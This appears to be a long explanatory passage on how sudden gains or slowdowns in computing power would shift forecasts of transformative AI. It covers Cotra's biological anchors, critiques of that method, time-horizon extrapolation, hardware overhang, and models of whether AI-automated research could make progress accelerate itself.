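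Finally, a fall in price changes how much people buy. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, a company that keeps its budget gets a thousand times as much. One that cuts its budget to a tenth gets 100 times as much, equal to 2.9 years of fivefold annual growth. One that finds new uses profitable at the lower price and spends ten times as much gains 5.7 years. Growth may then slow, because most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger purchases and longer runs, and a company that suddenly has all the computing it can use may stop increasing its orders.

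### What the 2010 announcement should have changed

By the formula, someone who read IBM's announcement of optical chips as an unexpected thousandfold gain would have moved their forecast by 11 years. This is because the fastest supercomputers had been gaining 87% a year.

The existing trend already accounted for almost all of the thousandfold gain. In 2010, people hoped for an exaflop machine only about half a year sooner than the old pace implied, and half a year of growth multiplies computing power by about 1.4.

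| Reading of the announcement | Factor | Years gained at 1.87 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected thousandfold gain | 1,000 | 11 |
| An exaflop machine half a year ahead of trend | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Optical links that save power, moderate data traffic | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| Optical links that save power, very heavy data traffic | 3.6 | 2 |

The last two rows use the hypothetical exaflop machine with links ten times as efficient, at 0.8 and 8 bits of traffic per FLOP. Even those gains did not clearly exceed the existing trend, since engineers needed such improvements just to stay on it. The announcement was still weak evidence that the trend would continue, and a forecaster who had feared a stall could reasonably have moved their predicted date a few months earlier.

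Frontier arrived about three years behind the trend, so a forecaster who tied AI to the top supercomputer should eventually have made the predicted date about three years later. But AI's use of computing power grew faster than this trend. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a well-known model of 2012, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That is almost equal to two successive thousandfold jumps in eight years, before any exaflop machine had appeared on the TOP500 list.

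An exaflop machine could have helped if it had arrived on time and its owners had lent it out. In 100 days it would have supplied 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 90 times the roughly 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But in 2018 nobody had shown that a language model of that size was worth training.

### When nobody knows the threshold

So far the threshold has been a single number. Forecasters don't know it, so many of them spread their probability over a range.

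Suppose that the required compute is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Each of the twelve orders of magnitude then has a probability of 8.3%. A thousandfold gain covers three of them, so it adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the available compute is enough. Ordinary growth of 15 times a year in effective compute, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, adds almost 10 points a year, so it would take 2.6 years to add the same 25 points.

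The result depends on how much of the range is left. If companies have already covered the first four orders of magnitude without success, all the probability is spread evenly over the remaining eight, and the next three add 37.5 percentage points.

If the distribution is bell-shaped, the probability added by a thousandfold gain also depends on where the gain falls. With a median of 10^35 FLOP and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, going from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP adds about 10 percentage points, while a thousandfold step centered on the median adds 24. Two people who agree on the size of a hardware breakthrough can therefore disagree about whether it matters because they expect the threshold in different places.

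### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to the report divides the question into how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much.

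Cotra's first step was a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the work that corresponds to one second of human thought. Existing neural networks suggested that a model of that kind would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then used the formula

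training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and N is the number of examples. N increases with the number of weights, because a larger network has more to learn.

H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is short for a model learning to write plausible English, where every word gives some feedback, but may be very long for a model learning to plan over several years. If F is 10^16 and the model needs 10^15 examples of one second each, training takes 10^31 FLOP. If each example lasts a year, training takes 3 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and she says the horizon length is her biggest source of uncertainty. A thousandfold gain in hardware covers three of the seven orders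 of magnitude in that range.

The neural-network calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, supplies three of Cotra's six anchors. The other three are:

- the lifetime anchor, which uses the computation one human brain performs while growing up
- the genome anchor, which assumes a model with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes
- the evolution anchor, which adds up the computation in all the animal brains that led to ours.

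She weighted each anchor and combined them into one distribution, with a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP. For the second question, she projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate the largest affordable training run in each year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's largest run. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

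### Twelve more orders of magnitude

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted most of this method but thought Cotra's threshold was too high. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude), he asks readers to imagine that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster. Projects that took 10^23 FLOP in the real world can now use 10^35, which is about Cotra's median. He asks how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. He later added that memory and bandwidth improve by the same factor, so that they don't limit what the faster computers can do.

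He suggests five projects that would use up the compute. One would enlarge AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 other games. Another would repeat evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that this would take about 10^41 FLOP, so the programmers would have to make the process a million times as efficient as natural evolution, for example by rewarding intelligence directly. A third would simulate a brain in rough detail for a year, which takes 10^25 FLOP, and repeat this ten billion times with small changes to see what works.

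Kokotajlo answers 90%, and says he would answer 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who answers 80% should expect transformative AI in around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did.

The same difference changes how much probability a thousandfold gain adds. If the probability is spread evenly between 10^23 and 10^35 FLOP, the gain adds 12.5 percentage points on Cotra's view and 22.5 on Kokotajlo's.

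The weakness of the thought experiment is that nobody knows how such large amounts of compute translate into results. There is no way to tell whether the search needs ten billion attempts or ten billion times as many, so even ten billion simulated brain-years might not be enough. Kokotajlo does at least make people say what they think would go wrong, which they don't have to do when they give only a probability distribution.

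### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. In his dialogue, the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing power it takes at each level of knowledge.

Only the first can be graphed, and Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. He compares forecasters to someone who looks for their keys under the streetlight because they can see better there.

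Yudkowsky illustrates the point with energy. Nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, as the brain does, because brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless. He thinks the same is true of computation, because "the resource gets consumed differently". In his view, people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

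Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, which would make 2021 methods about 50 times as efficient as 2006 methods. A researcher in 2006 could then have matched any 2021 result by using 50 times as much compute. He finds this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers.

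His test found a real error, but correcting the rate may be enough to fix it. At Epoch AI's rate of 3 times a year, methods would have improved 14-millionfold in those fifteen years. It is much less absurd that the researcher of 2006 would have needed 14 million times the computing power, though some results may have been out of reach with any amount of computing power.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still defends the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the result as a rough limit on how long AI will take. By the time somebody can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have found that route or a cheaper one. On this view, new knowledge can only bring the date forward. This is a fairly good reply to the energy comparison, because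 20 watts was never enough to train anything, whereas 10^35 FLOP might be. But Yudkowsky doubts that brute force would work at all, and if he is right, the calculation gives no limit.

### Why the 2052 forecast now looks late

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She assumed it would add about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data give 200%. She also made some smaller errors in the same direction. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 times she had assumed.

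Most of the error came from one study of image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 per year. Cotra chose a lower figure because she thought progress on a task as broad as transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on her figure than on any other in her forecast.

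The shift formula shows how much the growth rate mattered. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to a threshold of 10^35 means growing by twelve orders of magnitude. That takes almost 12 years at 10.7 times a year, reaching the threshold in about 2032, or almost 22 years at 3.6 times a year, reaching it in about 2042. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth to slow eventually. John Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, which also includes AI speeding up research.

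Astral Codex Ten counts this in Cotra's favour, because correcting one or two inputs produces a date that many forecasters now find plausible. It also notes that no new type of AI has replaced the one she assumed, although Yudkowsky had expected that to happen if progress took decades. But agreement with current opinion doesn't test the model, because nobody has yet built the AI in question. Changing one doubtful input also moves the model's date by ten or twenty years, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that such models can be adjusted to give almost any date. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

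In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI about a decade earlier. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included faster progress than she had expected and a higher chance that short training examples would be enough, and the change did not depend on a surprise in hardware.

### What a compute slowdown would do

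Recent forecasters worry more about compute growth slowing down than about a sudden gain. Unlike a sudden gain, a slowdown delays distant thresholds more than near ones. If growth falls from 5 times a year to 2.24 times (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), the time to reach any threshold doubles. A threshold 7 years away becomes 14 years away, and one 10 years away becomes 20.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated this for the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. On software tasks, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

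Their model has two steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, and found that tenfold more training compute nearly triples the time horizon. Second, they assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so that algorithmic progress also depends on compute. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too, and so does the growth of the time horizon.

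They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

These delays would be longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. In one version of the model that assumes this, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. More researchers would help only slightly. Even if staff numbers kept rising at the old rate, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by an estimated 45%. But the evidence comes from only two model families, and the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

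In the same model, a thousandfold gain in compute for training runs alone makes the time horizon about 23 times as long. That is 4.5 doublings, or 2.6 years at seven months each, which matches the formula's result for fifteenfold annual growth. If experiments also get a thousandfold more compute, algorithms would improve too. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so a thousandfold gain for both training and experiments would eventually be worth about ten doublings, or almost six years. The basic formula leaves out this extra gain because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute.

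#### How likely a slowdown is

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to build. Each further tenfold increase in size adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, worth more than $15 billion at the time, was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

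*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become an enormous commercial success, and that natural text for training will run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in compute would then take until about 2050.

Earlier warnings of a slowdown in training compute came too soon. CSET wrote that growth could not last long and might already be slowing, because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. Training runs have since kept growing about as fast. The limits were real, but companies were willing to spend far more than most people expected. Forecasts of a slowdown around 2029 depend on a similar guess about how much investors will spend.

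### Why forecasters now extrapolate task length

Several forecasters have stopped estimating how much compute human-level AI needs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its forecast on the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles every 170 days, AI systems will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in 2029, about four years after the forecast. Redwood chose that milestone because AI could then start to speed up AI research substantially. Compute still affects the date, and Redwood thinks compute growth will probably slow near the end of the four years.

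Testers can measure task length as AI improves, by checking whether systems can complete tasks of an hour or a day. With compute, nobody can tell whether a training run of 10^27 FLOP is a tenth or a billionth of what human-level AI requires. A trend in task length also includes the effects of both compute and algorithms, so the forecaster does not have to estimate the two separately, which is where Cotra went wrong.

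The remaining uncertainty is also smaller for time horizons than for compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Even a range from one week's work to one year's is only a factor of about 50, or 2.6 years if the time horizon doubles every 170 days. Uncertainty of twelve orders of magnitude in compute comes to nearly twelve years if compute grows 10.7 times a year. However, METR's tasks may not match real work, so a system with a measured time horizon of one month may not be able to do a month of a researcher's job.

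Forecasters who watch research automation directly can also change their minds without news about hardware. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) changed its forecast for progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to considerably faster. AI systems had become better than expected at large software projects whose results are easy to check, and better software around the models seemed likely to bring further gains. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many experts doubted forecasts that AGI would arrive soon during 2025, then in early 2026 began to predict that AI would soon accelerate its own development.

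## Would more computing power make AI progress accelerate itself?

Once AI systems can do AI research, more computing power could change the pace of progress as well as the dates of particular milestones. The shift formula covers only the dates. Suppose a thousandfold gain brings the first AI system capable of AI research forward from 2034 to 2030. Every later milestone also arrives four years early if progress continues at the old rate, but if the system speeds up progress, later milestones move forward by more than four years and come closer together.

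The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term in different ways. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for progress fast enough to fit years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which no real computer could achieve. That paper instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. A burst of progress after a sudden gain in computing power would count only if progress then kept speeding up by itself.

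### More copies and more experiments

A company whose AI could do research might use extra computing power to run more copies of it, run each copy faster, or test more ideas.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies one company could run today. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on jobs of up to eight hours. That gives

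10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or the daily output of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes an AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. With a thousand times the computing power, the same company could run 20 billion copies.

Extra copies of an AI might not all have useful work to do, because they can duplicate one another's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, treating human judgement about unfamiliar problems as the part of the work that can't be split up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also assumes that research needs many different tasks and that only humans can do some of them. Cheaper copies don't help with those tasks, though a more capable AI might take them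 over.

Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments. With a thousand times the computing power, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments of the present size, or the same number of experiments at a thousand times the size. But if training its largest model also takes a thousand times as much computing power, it can run no more full-size tests than before.

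### Why one copy does not think a thousand times faster

The speed of a large computer is its throughput, the total work it completes per second. Adding chips increases throughput much more than it reduces latency, the time one copy of an AI takes to finish a thought.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the hardware has to run the model's layers in order and read its weights from memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on one H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second:

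70 × 10^9 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 0.021 seconds per token,

or 48 tokens a second. If the owner buys 999 more chips and puts a copy on each, total output rises a thousandfold, but each copy still writes 48 tokens a second.

The thousand chips could instead share a single copy. Each would hold a thousandth of the weights and read them in 21 microseconds, but the chips would have to combine their results after every layer. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each combination takes 51.5 microseconds, the time Frontier needed to add up one small number across many nodes. Combining alone takes 4.1 milliseconds per token, so the copy runs about five times as fast instead of a thousand times. Engineers can do better with faster links and low-latency chips, but the layers still have to run one after another.

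Running an AI faster and running more copies of it also help with different problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists problems that are inherently serial, such as predicting how some physical systems develop or making a series of decisions that each depend on the last. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas in a day, but they cannot finish a chain of reasoning in a day if it takes one copy a thousand days. Salamon (2011) listed high serial speed and easy copying as separate reasons to expect fast progress after the first human-level AI. Exaflop machines got nearly all their speed by doing more operations at once, so they mainly help with running more copies.

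### Hardware that waits for software

In October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what happens if hardware is ready long before the software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from the argument by Moravec and others that human-level AI will come within two decades of cheap hardware that matches the brain, and probably before 2060.

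Sandberg explains the consequences in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford is big enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so AI's growth after that depends on how fast people build hardware. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past the point where it could run such an AI. When somebody writes the program, they can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang.

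Its size depends on how late the software arrives. If one AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, then a single machine could run the following numbers of copies, ignoring limits on memory:

| Software arrives | Machine | Copies on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Roadrunner, on Linpack | 1 |
| 2022 | Frontier, on Linpack | 1,100 |
| 2026 | Colossus 2, at 40% of its 16-bit peak | 580,000 |

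If hardware is the limit, a thousandfold hardware gain brings AI forward but leaves little computing power to spare. If software is the limit, AI arrives no sooner, but a thousand times as many copies can start work when it does. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth transition is hard to argue for. He thought an abrupt one would catch most societies unprepared, and he raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to.

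#### Objections to the overhang

Companies now make AI by training it, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. The software therefore cannot exist until the hardware is large enough to train it, and no large stock of machines sits unused in the meantime. This weakens the 2010 picture but leaves another kind of overhang, because the hardware that trained the AI can then run many copies of it. If training takes a billion times as much computation as running the AI for one second, a machine that trains it in 100 days can afterwards run about 116 copies at once. In practice, companies would have to take chips away from paying customers to run these copies.

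The software may also arrive gradually. AI systems already write code and run experiments, though they can't do a researcher's whole job. Each improvement uses the available hardware immediately, so the effect of the extra computing power is spread over several years instead of coming on one day. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion depends on a late breakthrough that turns weak systems into strong ones.

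Their argument also contains a tension. Sandberg attributes slow software progress to steps that more people can't speed up, and doubts that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten. He notes that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, with 20 times as many computer scientists, had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. But if adding human researchers can't speed up the crucial ideas, adding AI researchers may not either. Progress would accelerate sharply only if the AI copies were faster or cleverer than people, or if the work after the breakthrough were easier to divide.

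The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that more hardware produces proportionally more intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites findings that exponential hardware improvements bring only linear gains in performance. Another *Summary* of the paper notes that the number of transistors on a chip rose 33-millionfold in 50 years, yet computers are not 33 million times as intelligent. This is evidence against expecting ability to rise in proportion to FLOP/s. It is weaker evidence against the overhang, because intelligence has no natural unit and a modest gain on a test can separate an AI that assists workers from one that replaces them.

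### The research production function

To work out how much extra computing power speeds up research, economists use a formula that combines two inputs:

R = (aC^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r).

R is the amount of research per year, C is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labour by humans or AI. The weight a describes how much computing power matters compared with labour. The exponent r describes how easily one input can replace the other. In this example, a is 0.5 and C and L both start at 1, so R also starts at 1. C then increases 1,000-fold while L stays the same.

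When r gets close to 0, the formula turns into R = C^0.5 × L^0.5, and research rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. When r is −1, each input needs the other, and

R = 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1) ≈ 2.

| How the inputs combine | r | Research after a thousandfold rise in one input |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 1 | 500 times |
| Moderate substitution | close to 0 | 32 times |
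| Each needs the other | −1 | 2 times |
| Fixed proportions | minus infinity | no change |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how AI companies might pace their work, illustrates a similar square-root rule, in which quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

Since a is 0.5, the table also shows what happens when labour rises a thousandfold and computing power stays fixed, as in a software-driven acceleration, where better AI provides ever more research labour on the same chips. With r close to 0, a millionfold increase in labour still raises research a thousandfold. With r at −1, the first tenfold increase raises research to 1.8 times its old level, and further increases can never more than double it from that old level, because the AI researchers lack the computing power to test their extra ideas.

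The ceiling of 2 depends on the values chosen for a and r. If a is only 0.1, which means computing power matters less, the ceiling is 10. If a stays at 0.5 but r is −0.5, the ceiling is 4.

A thousandfold hardware gain increases research output much more after this stall than before it. With r at −1 and labour already a million times its starting level, raising C from 1 to 1,000 increases research from about 2 to about 2,000. This multiplies the output of AI researchers by a thousand, whereas the same hardware gain only doubled the output of human researchers. More computing power may therefore do little to start a software-driven acceleration but a great deal to prolong one.

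### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. They collected headcounts, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They measured substitution by σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). If σ is above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research.

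The first version measures computing power in FLOP and gives σ = 2.58. With that value and a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in either input alone would raise research about 330-fold. The second version measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. It gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments doesn't increase research.

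Both versions use the same history, in which companies spent a falling share of their money on wages. The first version measures computing power in FLOPs, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' time. Buyers shift spending toward a cheaper input when it can replace the other one, so this version implies that computing power and researchers are substitutes. The second version measures computing power in experiments of nearly full size, which became more expensive even relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on computing power, as buyers do when they can't replace an input, so this version implies that the two are complements.

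Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The answer depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large models. If they do, a clever researcher can save computing power by testing ideas on small models first. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other methods behave differently at full size.

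The data are also too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments per year, so the second version cannot show how companies would have changed that number when prices changed. When they calculated chip prices differently, the first version's estimate fell just below the threshold of 1, to 0.89.

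Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, software progress can explode only if each advance makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would cause an explosion. They consider that condition implausible.

#### Algorithms that need large machines

Better algorithms may themselves depend on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that AI methods have improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

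capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T^2, however good the algorithms become. If much better algorithms are already waiting, a thousandfold increase in T raises capability a millionfold.

Nobody knows how close this is to the truth. Companies may have found methods that suit large models only because they knew that larger machines were coming. With fixed hardware, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small models.

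### Do better ideas keep coming?

Even with plenty of computing power for experiments, progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe a company in which AI does all the research by

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software means more or better AI researchers, so A appears on both sides of the equation. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

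The values for λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates from the history of three fields of AI research average 1.40 and 1.01, respectively. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress takes five weeks.

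There is good reason to doubt the estimate. For two of the three fields, the plausible range includes ratios of λ to β below 1, at which progress slows down. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that it can at most double the speed. The estimated λ is probably too high because it includes some of the effect of computing power, which grew quickly during the same years. If λ is really 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of 17 months. If the ratio is also too high, the speed-up may not happen at all.

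In this model, more computing power speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether it sustains itself. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that progress tends to fade, and software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months. A thousandfold gain in hardware gives a thousand times as many AI researchers and makes progress 32 times as fast, so the first doubling takes about four days. Each doubling then cuts the pace to 71% of what it was. After ten doublings, about 11 months later, the software is a thousand times as good, which society would notice, but the pace has fallen back to where it was before the hardware gain.

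Real progress could hardly go that fast, because some steps take a fixed time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. A faster machine would shorten a run of a given size, but companies have usually preferred to train bigger models.

### Better chips and more of them

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving chip technology or increasing chip production. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* focuses on software because a company can run better software on the chips it already has. New hardware takes years of design, manufacturing and construction. Frontier, for example, passed an exaflop three years after the Department of Energy ordered it.

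| Feedback loop | What AI contributes | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | better algorithms, data and training methods | experiments and training runs, often months |
| Chip technology | faster or more efficient chip designs | design and manufacturing, usually years |
| Chip production | money and labour for factories and data centres | construction and power supply, usually years |

The loops can support one another. Tom Davidson and colleagues have worked out when several loops together can sustain progress, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. If 1% better AI brings in 0.5% more revenue, and 1% more revenue leads to 0.8% more chips, the two links together have a strength of 0.4. In a simplified case, progress sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.7 fades on its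 own, but adding a chip loop of 0.4 brings the total to 1.1, so progress can sustain itself as long as manufacturers keep making more chips.

According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion in AI progress, even if some tasks resist automation. This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured how many tasks will resist automation.

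The AI companies' cycle of revenue and larger machines is already a weak form of the production loop. Factors outside engineers' control can slow it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for larger machines.

### Are the present loops strong enough?

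Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product is above 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the extra research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score
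- the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

They take the first to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and the third to be 6.5. If x is the unknown second quantity, the condition is

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15.

AI progress would sustain itself if each improvement of one point, the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, made research about 15% more productive.

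For the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points less. AI then gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only part of research. In a survey of technical workers by METR, the reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling comes to only 4% a point.

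The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% a point would be enough. That average covers 16 points, so it may also understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19% a point.

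The present loop probably doesn't sustain itself, but the margin is too small for such rough data to rule out that it does. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost would fall by only about half. Progress would then stall until AI also learned to improve the other process.

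### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on research automation comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing code by hand to using chatbots for short pieces, and then to agents that write whole files. The companies' own figures for 2026 have risen quickly:

| Company | Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
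| Anthropic | share of approved code written by AI | from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | share of research compute used for running coding AI | 100 times as large after six months, reported in July 2026 |

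The first two rows come from Chan and colleagues, and the others from Cunningham and colleagues. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also describes an OpenAI chart of AI use by the company's median researcher. By his account, the cost rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 a day in late August.

These figures show that researchers rely on AI far more than they did a year earlier, but not how much faster their research goes. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and spending measures the resources put into research rather than the results. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its models from the previous year. This is a more direct measure of research progress, though it tests only single decisions.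 Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

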